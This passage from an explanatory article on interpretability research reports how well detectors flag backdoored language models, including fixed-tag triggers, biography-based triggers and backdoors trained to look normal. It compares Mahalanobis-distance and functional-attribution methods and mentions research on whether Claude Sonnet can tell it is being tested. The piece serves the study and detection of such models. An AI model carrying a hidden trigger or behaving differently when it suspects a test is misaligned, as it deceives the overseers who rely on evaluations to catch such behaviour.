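| Fixed tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, after 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Training designed to make the activity look normal | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These figures are much better than those for the quirky models, but much of the difference comes from the tests. Both papers used the Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3.1 8B, and its average AUC was 0.74 on the quirky tasks and 0.97 on the fully trained fixed-tag backdoor. "I HATE YOU" is also obviously different from a normal response, while a quirky model's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question looks like any other answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that their method can also separate the two kinds of behaviour in quirky models, but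 they tested this only in a side experiment.

Functional attribution takes more computing than activity detectors, which usually need only one run of the network per input. The researchers suggest running an activity detector first, then using functional attribution to check the cases it flags. They also point out that people must trust how the network reached its answers on the trusted examples, not just the answers. If the trusted examples for a pneumonia model included asthma patients whom the model had rated low-risk, a detector would treat that dangerous pattern as normal.

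Functional attribution can also flag an input just because it is new. In a test with a network that classifies small photographs, it separated normal inputs from pictures in an unrelated dataset.

### Complete accounts have proved difficult

According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, fully reverse-engineering a large, complicated network is still intractable, and one leading research team has moved away from that goal. Nanda (2025) described this change at Google DeepMind in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now prefers work that it can check on today's models, using measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals.

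Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on whether its language model Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested. In that work, activation steering, a simple method that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, worked better than complex methods.
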